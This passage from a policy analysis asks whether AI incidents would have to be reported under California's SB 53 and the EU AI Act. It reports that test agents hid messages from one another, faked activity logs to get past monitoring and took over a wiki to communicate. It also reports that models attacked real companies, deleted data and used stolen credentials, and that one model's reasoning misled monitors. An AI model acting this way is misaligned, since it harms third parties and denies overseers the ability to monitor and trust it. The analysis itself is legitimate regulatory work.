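The deception clause is harder to rule out because it doesn't require harm. About 700 agents joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Faking logs looks very much like a deceptive technique for subverting a developer's monitoring.

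KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to elicit deception. If the exclusion doesn't apply, the answer depends on whether the faked logs demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, on which reasonable people could disagree.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. In the remarks Mission Local quotes, he did not say which part of the definition the hack failed to meet. METR did not publish its findings until later that month. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether this incident involved deception.

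The hack might have met a threshold that was worded differently. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack, but the governor vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

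### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic described the three incidents it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and in September it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four, the prompt told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

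- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it realized that the company was real.
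- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after it failed to abort its task.

Anthropic reports no deaths or injuries, and the damage it describes is far below $1 billion. It also found that the models never tried to conceal their actions. So none of the four incidents was reportable under the wording of California's SB 53. Mission Local also writes that the law did not cover the Anthropic incidents or a similar one at Meta. The same should be true of Google's case unless somebody was hurt or the model deceived Google.

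The finding of no concealment is complicated, at least for Mythos 5. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Either it was mistaken, or it was leaving a false account for anyone who monitored its reasoning. When Anthropic later ran new monitors on the transcript, that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and miss the attack. Anthropic calls the behavior "biased reasoning" and found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. That judgment, which only Anthropic was in a position to make, helps keep the incident outside the deception clause.

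Anthropic's account of what went wrong also changed. On July 30 it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (alignment is whether the model behaves as its developer intends). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and two alignment problems. In September the company called the models' actions misaligned and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

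A legal deadline would have fallen before most of this. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on July 24, so a California report would have been due by August 8. Under the 72-hour rule that starts in New York and Illinois in January, the report would have been due by about July 27. A report filed on either date would probably have contained the most lenient of the three explanations. It might also have left out the deleted records, which appear in the September account but not the July one.

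It is also unclear how many incidents Anthropic would have had to report. Anthropic counts four, but they took place over seven test runs, four of which attacked the same company. The count also depends on how thoroughly a developer searches. The first search missed one of the incidents, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

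### What the companies told governments

The table compares the incidents whose dates are best documented. It includes another OpenAI case, in which agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to communicate with one another, posting about 18,000 messages.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the public | Known contact with governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
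| OpenAI, Hugging Face | By mid-July | July, after Hugging Face had stopped the attack | July 21 | Told the EU's AI Office and law enforcement |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | July 24 | July 30 | Gave the AI Office documents |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | September | None made public |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Spring | Weeks before telling the public | September 5 | Filed an incident report with the European Commission |

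Even the date in the first row is debatable. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, so a strict regulator might have started the reporting period two months earlier.

In its July account, Anthropic says it notified its evaluation partner, the affected organizations and the team that runs the software registry. It mentions no government. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the office judged insufficient. The office then sent the companies formal requests for information.

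The clearest example of a formal filing is OpenAI's report on a hijacked German wiki, an incident with no measurable harm. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the report but would not say when OpenAI filed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. A count of OpenAI's formal reports would therefore include the wiki incident but not RubyGems.

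### Does EU law cover a test that goes wrong?

It is unclear whether the EU required any reports on the security-test incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that nobody is sure how the exemption applies when a model leaves a contained test and affects real systems.

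OpenAI has said that an internal model it never released was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web. If the exemption covers that model, OpenAI may have had no duty to report one of the best-known AI incidents of the year. The purpose of the rule supports Herbosch's view that the incident was reportable, since the attack affected Hugging Face just as much as it would have if the model had been released. But lawyers whom Constantin cites read the exemption as excluding testing from the rule.

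Even if the Act applies, the harm has to be serious. A bulk download of user data and some deleted records might count as serious harm to property. If any of the data belonged to people in Europe, it might also breach obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice has a category that fits better, serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline. A signatory that learned of such a breach on July 24 would have had until July 29 to report it.

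The Commission may soon give an answer. In early December it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### A death after conversations with a chatbot

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. The son died in April 2025, before either California's or the EU's reporting duty began, so the case can only be used to test how the wording of those duties would apply if the same thing happened today and the allegations were true.

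California's law would probably not require a report. Nobody stole the model or changed its weights, it did not deceive its developer, and a single death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The only remaining ground is "loss of control", which the law does not define. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot that ignores its developer's rules on self-harm is out of control, but then almost any harmful malfunction would count, and the other clauses would hardly be needed.

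The EU's definition is much easier to meet because the Act covers an incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). By the reasoning of the Commission's misread-scan example, a chatbot could count as indirectly leading to a suicide even though the person made the final decision.

The duty might not cover the chatbot, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the source of that example, applies only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't one. If the chatbot runs on a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the model's provider may still have to report the death under the Act's separate duty for such models. A chatbot built on a smaller model could have the same conversation without triggering that duty.

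The provider would still have to decide whether its model played a part. Under the Code, it has ten days to report after learning that the model was involved, and a company that disputes the involvement in court may also deny having learned of it. Carmakers can't delay reporting on these grounds, because NHTSA's order treats a lawsuit as notice of a crash whether or not the claim is true. The Commission has tried to make filing easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but this may not reassure a company's lawyers while a family is suing it.

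### Ten incidents and one flowchart

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried a more systematic test. They designed a flowchart for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then applied it to ten documented cases, using the law as it stood in April 2026. The flowchart has eight criteria:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing laws exclude it, for example because it was military?
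3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? If so, the incident escalates at once, even without harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing it require other countries' help?
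7. Did it do permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

An "escalate" incident calls for international coordination, an "alert" calls for sharing information, and a "discard" needs no international response. The bar for an international response is higher than for a duty to report, so a discarded incident might still deserve a report to a national regulator.

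| Incident | Outcome | Relevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers using Claude | Escalate | Targets in several countries |
| Sexualized deepfakes made with Grok | Escalate | About 6,700 images an hour at the peak |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Little harm, but a large potential for it |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Deaths and hospital stays reported, with no single event |
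| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Military targeting systems | Discard | Outside the scope |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate | Treated as a cluster |
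| Russian articles planted in AI training data | Escalate | Ten chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time |

Gomez and colleagues conclude that the flowchart works reliably for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role is clear, but less reliably for harm that builds up from many small events. They found that nobody could say whether the harm would have happened without AI when looking at a single conversation or image. Grouping the events under the fourth criterion made them visible.

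But grouping did not fully solve the problem. Gomez and colleagues escalated both the deepfakes and the psychological harm at the severity step, which requires level 4, yet they report that neither reached level 4 in any category of harm on their written scale. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the flowchart has no rule for adding those scores together. If the researchers had followed it strictly, they would have missed two of the five incidents they escalated. They appear to have relied on their own judgment of how serious these cases were, which was probably right, but another team might not have done the same.

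The third criterion is also hard to apply consistently. The hacking campaign was escalated immediately, although spies who misuse a model don't clearly fit any of the three triggers. The coding agent case led only to an alert, although the paper classifies it as loss of control. Perhaps this was because nobody could show that the developer had lost control of the agent without knowing who the developer was.

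These results don't give an error rate, because the same team designed the flowchart, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes, with no independent set of right answers. The last two incidents also overlap, since both include the same entry in a public incident database. The team varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when an outcome would change, but the paper doesn't list the results of those variants.

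The flowchart would treat the Hugging Face attack quite differently from California's law. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment, so the third criterion would probably escalate the incident immediately, without proof of injury or damage. Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open, so it is more debatable whether Anthropic "lost control" of them. Their case might receive only an alert.

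### Facts, wording and judgment

The table lists the deciding factor for each of the main legal questions about the OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions and the chatbot death. Only the entry naming Cal OES reflects an official decision.

| Question | Answer | What mainly decides it |
|---|---|---|
| California: did the intrusions kill or injure anyone? | No, as far as anyone knows | Facts |
| California: did they cause catastrophic damage? | No | Facts |
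| California: did OpenAI's agents deceive it in the way the law means? | Arguable, though Cal OES said the hack fell below the threshold | Wording |
| California: did Claude deceive Anthropic? | Probably not | Developer's judgment |
| EU: does the Act cover tests of unreleased models? | Unsettled | Wording |
| EU: was the harm from the intrusions serious? | Unsettled | Wording |
| California: is the chatbot death reportable? | Probably not | Wording |
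| EU: is the chatbot death reportable? | Possibly, if the duty covers the model | Wording, then developer's judgment |

The facts settle only two of the eight questions, and both are about countable harm, like the injuries and towed vehicles in a crash report. Better investigation would not settle most of the others, because people who agreed on what happened could still disagree about what "deceptive", "serious" or "testing" means.

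## Can one threshold cover different types of harm?

A car crash is one physical event, with a place, a time and usually some visible damage. AI systems can injure people, cost them money, violate their rights, manipulate them or leak their data. A developer may also find, before anyone gets hurt, that its model has made a catastrophe more likely. One threshold may not be able to cover all of this, since there is no obvious way to say whether a discriminatory job rejection is worse than a stolen password.

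A crash is police-reportable if it involves an injury, enough property damage or, in some states, a towed vehicle. The standard can therefore cover very different harms without converting them to a common unit, such as putting a dollar value on a broken wrist.

### A cutoff for each type of harm

The rule extends to any number of harm types. Let *sₖ* be the severity of the harm of type *k* that an event causes, and *tₖ* the cutoff for that type:

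> an event is reportable if *sₖ* ≥ *tₖ* for at least one type *k*

An AI version might set the cutoffs at a hospital stay, a $10,000 loss and a leak of 1,000 people's data. To apply it, people only need to judge whether each harm reaches its own cutoff, not how much worse one grade is than the next. This is an advantage because, as *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues, people may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than inconvenience, yet disagree about how much worse. The drawback is that harms can't add up, so an event that falls just short of every cutoff isn't reportable, however many kinds of harm it does.

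A shared rule can still distort comparisons between developers whose products cause different types of harm. Suppose developer C runs a companion chatbot and developer D runs a tool that pays invoices. In one year, C's chatbot harms 80 people badly enough that they see a doctor and another 20 badly enough that they go to hospital. D's tool causes 80 losses of between $1,000 and $10,000 and 20 losses above $10,000.

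| Rule | Reports from C | Reports from D |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay, or a loss above $1,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Doctor's visit, or a loss above $10,000 | 100 | 20 |

Both developers follow the same rule in each row, but either can look five times as bad as the other. The comparison is fair only if the mildest reportable injury is about as bad as the mildest reportable loss. Better data can't settle whether it is, because that is a value judgment.

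A regulator could avoid the judgment by publishing separate counts for each type of harm and comparing chatbots only with chatbots. The cutoff for financial loss then wouldn't matter to C, though each count would be smaller and therefore more subject to chance. This would be better than setting each cutoff so that the worst 10% of events of each type qualify. If most invoice errors are trivial and most chatbot injuries are grave, the 10% rule would count some trivial errors and leave out some grave injuries.

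Crash-reporting rules involve the same kind of judgment, though hardly anyone discusses it. A rule that covers any injury and any damage above $1,000 counts a bruised rib and a $1,001 dent equally. When North Dakota raised its damage threshold from $1,000 to $4,000, it quadrupled the amount of damage that counts as much as a bruise. Legislators were thinking about inflation and paperwork, which is reasonable while the threshold only determines who files a report. But when someone uses the total number of reports to measure safety, the threshold also determines how much damage is treated as equivalent to an injury. Robotaxi companies mostly avoid this problem because their cars all cause roughly the same mix of injuries and damage. The mix of harms varies much more among AI developers.

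### Classifications of harm and severity scales

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, developed a widely used classification after labeling about 100 AI incidents. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, divide harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or a lost income, is material, so an outsider can verify it afterward. Intangible harm, such as psychological harm, lost privacy or biased treatment, usually can't be observed directly. They give the example of a child who sees a violent video on YouTube. Someone might see the child cry, but the video could do the same harm to a child who didn't cry or who watched it alone.

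Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible from intangible harm because people agree more readily about tangible harm, while reasonable people often disagree about whether intangible harm occurred. A threshold limited to tangible harm would therefore be easier to apply consistently, but it would leave out much of what people fear from AI, including discrimination and most manipulation.

The CSET framework didn't grade severity. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) added a scale with five levels for each of ten harm types. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses this scale to rate incidents from a public database. The table shows three of the ten types, from the version MIT FutureTech published for a survey of experts.

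| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
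| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

No single level on the MIT scale would work as the cutoff for every type of harm, because the levels don't match well enough across types. Level 3 includes both a leak of 2,000 people's data and an accident that kills 99. It starts at one death or $1 million, while level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, so the implied value of a death falls from $1 million to $100,000. California's figures for a catastrophe, 50 people or $1 billion, imply $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. On the MIT scale, 51 deaths would be level 3 and $1 billion of property damage would be level 4.

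The scale is also too coarse at the bottom to support a threshold like the police-reportable standard. Level 1 includes a $1,000 dent, a minor injury and events that did no harm.

Mylius writes that the levels are not meant to be equivalent across harm types, but people who need a single answer tend to treat them that way. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks was likely to be. If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts were to use the highest level reached, following the same "or" rule. The researchers concede that the levels may not be equivalent. For example, "authoritarian lock-in" shares level 5 with a million deaths but might belong nearer to 100 million. They used the scale because it was the best they could find.

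*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) shows more openly how it compares different harms. Its severity table defines six levels by number of deaths (1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million) and converts each level into other harms, such as dollars and lost jobs, so readers can see the conversions and dispute them. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their own flowchart involves "implicit commensuration", meaning that they treat different kinds of harm as comparable without saying how. They add that such scales favor harms that are easy to count. Existing scales also ignore who gets hurt, so a sexual deepfake of a child can receive the same grade as one of an adult.

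### Whether raters agree

Matched cutoffs would be of little use if two people graded the same event differently. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents for each of the ten harm types. Their agreement was 0.31, conventionally called "fair", on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts' limited agreement made that an easy standard to meet.

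The 0.31 may overstate the disagreement. Most incidents involve only a few types of harm, so most ratings are probably level 1, and this statistic can be low in such cases even when raters usually agree. Ten incidents is also a very small sample. Still, the result gives no reason to think that two companies would grade their own incidents alike.

People seem to agree more about what kind of harm occurred than about how severe it was. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently labeled 150 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the category of harm but only moderate on how the AI had failed and on which cases to flag as the worst. In spot checks, Mylius found that the language model's rating differed from a human's by one or two levels for about 20% of incidents, more often for harms without a number attached.

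However, people don't always agree on how to classify reports of physical harm. Mengesha and colleagues had three people decide which database entries described injuries from self-driving cars, and four people decide which described chatbots encouraging self-harm. Average agreement was 0.56 for the cars and 0.68 for the chatbots. With so few raters the difference means little, but it is a reason not to assume that a visible injury makes a report easy to classify.

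### One fault and many people

Crashes are easy to count because each has its own place and time. Reports of the same robotaxi crash mostly share an identifier. After merging reports by that identifier, Jang found only five more duplicate pairs among 2,668 incidents.

AI incidents often have no such boundary. Hoffmann and Frase recount how journalists revealed in 2018 that the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud based on a risk-prediction system. That could count as one incident (one faulty system) or thousands (one for each family). Sidhu and colleagues also raise the problem of how to count harm when one model is used in many separate deployments. As with California's "single incident", the way harm is counted can also determine whether an event is reportable.

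The self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues shows how much the choice of unit matters. They searched two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The table compares what they found with their estimates of how many such conversations took place.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
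|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Instances those entries describe | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | Over 5,000-fold |
| Entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10-fold |
| Harms in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 4 | 4-fold |
| Estimated harmful conversations in the US | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

Six of the 12 entries for 2025 concerned individual people and three described safety tests. The other three were composite stories, two of which account for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 instances. One reported how many of OpenAI's users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, which isn't the same as a chatbot having encouraged them. The other covered chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. The total therefore mixes people, personas and tests, so it is unclear what one "instance"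 is.

The OECD monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so it can count a lawsuit reported months after a death as a second incident.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which Gomez and colleagues cite, offers a partial solution. It requires financial firms to combine related computer incidents that share a root cause. Under a similar rule for AI, the Dutch case would be one incident, and the report could also state how many families it affected. But companies can define a root cause broadly or narrowly. One developer could attribute all its self-harm conversations to its chatbot's tendency to agree with users and file one report for the whole year, while another might file one for each version of its model. Requiring every report to state the number of people affected would reduce this problem, because analysts could then recount the incidents by person.

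### Harms that are small one at a time

Some harms don't come from a single fault, and no single case would reach any sensible threshold. One conversation that leaves a lonely person slightly more dependent on a chatbot is hardly an incident, but a hundred million such conversations might be a serious problem. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms like this, which continue at a low level across a large population and have no clear beginning or end.

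As an example, they cite OpenAI's disclosure that around 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 500,000 people, showed possible signs of serious mental-health trouble. That figure doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been unwell anyway. But if ChatGPT made even 1% of them worse, it would have harmed 5,000 people in a week, possibly without one reportable event.

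According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, its scale now covers 13 types of harm, including newly added ones such as psychological harm. MIT says the scale misses diffuse harms such as lost jobs because it still rates one incident at a time.

Grouping the conversations into one incident doesn't help much either, because a condition that never ends would always be above the threshold. Gomez and colleagues suggest adapting how banks handle fraud. Banks expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer would measure how often a harm occurs and report an abnormal rise. If 5 in every 10,000 conversations normally involved the harm and the tolerance was 7, an update that raised the rate to 9 would trigger a report.

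This could work well for early warning, but it is a poor basis for comparing companies. A developer with a steady rate of 50 in 10,000 would never report, while one whose rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 might have to. To compare them, a regulator would need their rates, measured in the same way. Gomez and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish figures on overlapping but different problems, and only as occasional research.

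### Delayed and disputed causes

A driver doesn't have to know what caused a crash before reporting it, but most AI rules require a judgment about cause. Hoffmann and Frase count a harm as an AI harm only if it would not have happened without the AI's behavior, whereas EU law also covers indirect harm. When someone dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, nobody may ever know whether the person would have died without those conversations.

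Some harms also stay hidden for years. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that penalizes people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to investigate, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone noticing the pattern, so there is no day on which the lender could have discovered an incident.

Including indirect harm can change which problems look most serious. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzed MIT's separate ratings of direct, indirect and inferred harm for 1,498 incidents. On its measure of how far ratings lean toward the severe end, malicious content ranked highest for direct harm, while financial loss ranked highest for inferred harm. The inferred ratings are a language model's guesses from incomplete reports, so they are a weak basis for a legal duty.

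One alternative is to copy the Standing General Order's 30-second window, which uses timing instead of cause to decide what must be reported. A chatbot rule could cover any suicide within 30 days of a conversation about suicide. Developers could apply it easily when they knew of a death, though they often wouldn't know. But people who discuss suicide with a chatbot are already at higher risk, so a chatbot that many of them use for help would accumulate many reports even if it prevented deaths. Thirty seconds is short enough to make coincidence fairly unlikely in a car crash, and there is no comparable window for a harm that develops over months.

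Reports could instead record how certain the cause is. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification of AI failures that marks each label "known" or "potential". If incident reports carried a similar mark, a regulator could use the doubtful cases as early warnings and leave them out when comparing companies.

### Near misses and other events before harm

If a car stops a foot short of a cyclist, there is no crash and nothing to report to the police. In the formula above, every *sₖ* is zero for a near miss, so no choice of cutoffs can make it reportable. This omission matters more for AI than for cars, because some of the events that worry governments most, such as the theft of a dangerous model, happen before anyone is hurt.

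Hoffmann and Frase distinguish a harm event, in which harm definitely occurred, from a harm issue, in which harm had a reasonable probability of occurring. A near miss is a harm issue in which the danger was imminent. For example, a flaw that could let a hospital's AI system recommend the wrong dose is a harm issue. A case in which a nurse catches the wrong dose just before giving it is a near miss.

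The distinction is harder to apply to intangible harm. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, the platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues call this a strong near miss because criminals could have done far more with the data, but the owners of those email addresses had already suffered a privacy breach.

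In principle, a regulator could grade an event before any harm occurs by multiplying the size of the possible harm by its probability. If a stolen model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected toll would be ten deaths. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the expected toll would be a tenth of a death. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart, so a cutoff based on them would depend almost entirely on who made the estimate.

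A list of named events avoids the estimate. Under the World Health Organization's rules, countries must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues would treat an AI event this way if there is little time to act, if severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and if nobody can see both the danger and its results. A developer may know that thieves copied its model, for instance, but not what they did with it. The rule then becomes:

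> an event is reportable if *sₖ* ≥ *tₖ* for at least one type *k*, or if it is on the list

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses national arrangements for AI safety, has separate criteria for whether a country requires incident reports and whether its rules explicitly cover near misses. Regulators should also count incidents and near misses separately, because otherwise a company could make itself look safer by no longer searching for near misses.

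## How does the way a system is deployed change what gets reported?

Even if all developers apply the same threshold, they can report only the events they learn about. A company that runs its own chatbot can search the conversations for signs of trouble, while a company that publishes its model for download may not know who uses it. The amount of use also varies between companies, and AI has no agreed measure of use equivalent to miles driven.

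### What the developer can see

Developers usually see the most in consumer chat, where people talk to the developer's own product. Sidhu and colleagues describe automated filters that check messages as they arrive and slower programs that review flagged conversations and stored logs. OpenAI used this kind of access to estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the logs don't show what happens after the user closes the app. If that person comes to harm, a relative or doctor will probably know first, and the developer may hear of it months later from a lawsuit or a journalist.

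Businesses mostly use models through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. OpenAI keeps the requests and answers for up to 30 days by default, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks company policies. If someone complains to a business in March about advice its chatbot gave in January, OpenAI may no longer have a record of the conversation. The European Commission has warned that evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time a developer learns of an incident, according to act legal.

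Some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the developer keeps nothing after processing a request. Software can still check each exchange as it happens, but can't connect it to others. OpenAI, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. For example, a hacker might split an attack into fifty harmless-looking requests.

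Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic responded to this problem differently. Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The rule now also covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 unless Anthropic authorizes an exception, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. OpenAI kept zero retention and began testing software that looks for patterns in content the customer stores. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert.

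Anthropic has since designed a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated monitors search the data for serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to look at them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from fall 2026.

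A category and a severity grade would be enough to add one to a count, but not enough to complete California's incident report, which asks for a description and the reasons the incident qualifies. The developer would have to get those from the customer. (OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer to investigate a severe risk, after giving written notice.)

The choice of cloud service can affect what gets reported. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the retained data stays with Amazon, but Anthropic handles it when they use Claude Platform on AWS, another Amazon offering. If the same model caused the same harm to a customer on each service, Anthropic could have records of only one case.

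Agents that work inside a customer's systems create a further gap, because the developer may see what the agent did but not its consequences. If an agent deletes a clinic's appointment records, the developer's log might show an ordinary command to delete a folder, while the clinic finds out when patients arrive for appointments it has no record of. Anthropic's new system covers its coding agent, Claude Code, so warnings about agents may also go only to the customer.

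Developers see the least of how a model is used when they publish its weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, and no logs go back to the developer. The EU's Code of Practice suggests substitutes for logs, including watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. That might turn up a virus someone wrote with the model, but it is unlikely to reveal a private conversation that went badly.

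Some developers also try to make their models' output traceable. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published policies of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly described a way to trace output after it leaves the developer's control. NVIDIA, for instance, says it embeds watermarks. A watermark can help show which model produced a harmful text, but only after someone has found the text.

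When a company uses a model only internally, it can keep every log and outsiders have none, but it still has to read the logs to find incidents in them. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, and Anthropic's first search of its test runs missed one of its four incidents. If the harm stays inside the company, the public may never hear of it. California legislators dropped a plan to make developers publish risk assessments of internally used models, according to a State Assembly analysis. The summaries that large developers send the state instead are confidential.

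### How incidents come to light

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

Part of the difference may be temporary, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for older kinds of software. But a monitor that detects server crashes won't necessarily detect wrong answers from a working server, and users often reported those. The monitors for AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0%, against 3.8% for other services), so making them more sensitive would have created more work for the staff who check the alerts.

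Both customers and Microsoft's own engineers reported these faults. The 38.3% is a share of the incidents Microsoft recorded, so it doesn't measure how many went unnoticed. If users had stopped complaining, the monitors would have appeared to catch nearly everything.

### Who has to report

California, New York and Illinois put the duty to report on the developer in every type of deployment, even where only a customer could have noticed the harm. The clinic with the deleted records could tell California as a member of the public, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the law doesn't require it to. (The deletion would count as a critical safety incident only if, say, the developer had lost control of the model and a patient was injured as a result.)

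The reporting periods in California and under the EU's Code start only when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that never learns of one never faces a deadline. It is unclear whether a developer has "discovered" an incident if its software warns a customer but none of the developer's employees see the warning. NHTSA avoided much of this problem for cars by counting vehicle data as notice of a crash.

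Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, a company that builds a hiring tool on another company's model and sells it under its own name will have to report serious incidents. The model's developer may have to report the same incidents. One incident could therefore produce two reports, or none if each company assumes the other will file.

Elsewhere, the duty to report incidents seldom falls on developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no frontier developer, including the EU. It identifies 27 provisions that impose or recommend incident reporting. Only nine apply to the model's developer or the system's provider. Three of those nine are binding and in force, and all three are EU law. Among the other 18, voluntary guidelines in South Korea recommend that financial companies report AI incidents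 to their regulator.

Making deployers report helps because a bank, for example, will usually notice a wrong payment before the developer does. But the bank can't tell whether the same fault has affected other banks, while the developer might be able to if it kept the data. In the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found no rule requiring anyone to combine reports from different companies, so a fault that does a little damage in many places could go unrecognized.

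### What could take the place of miles driven

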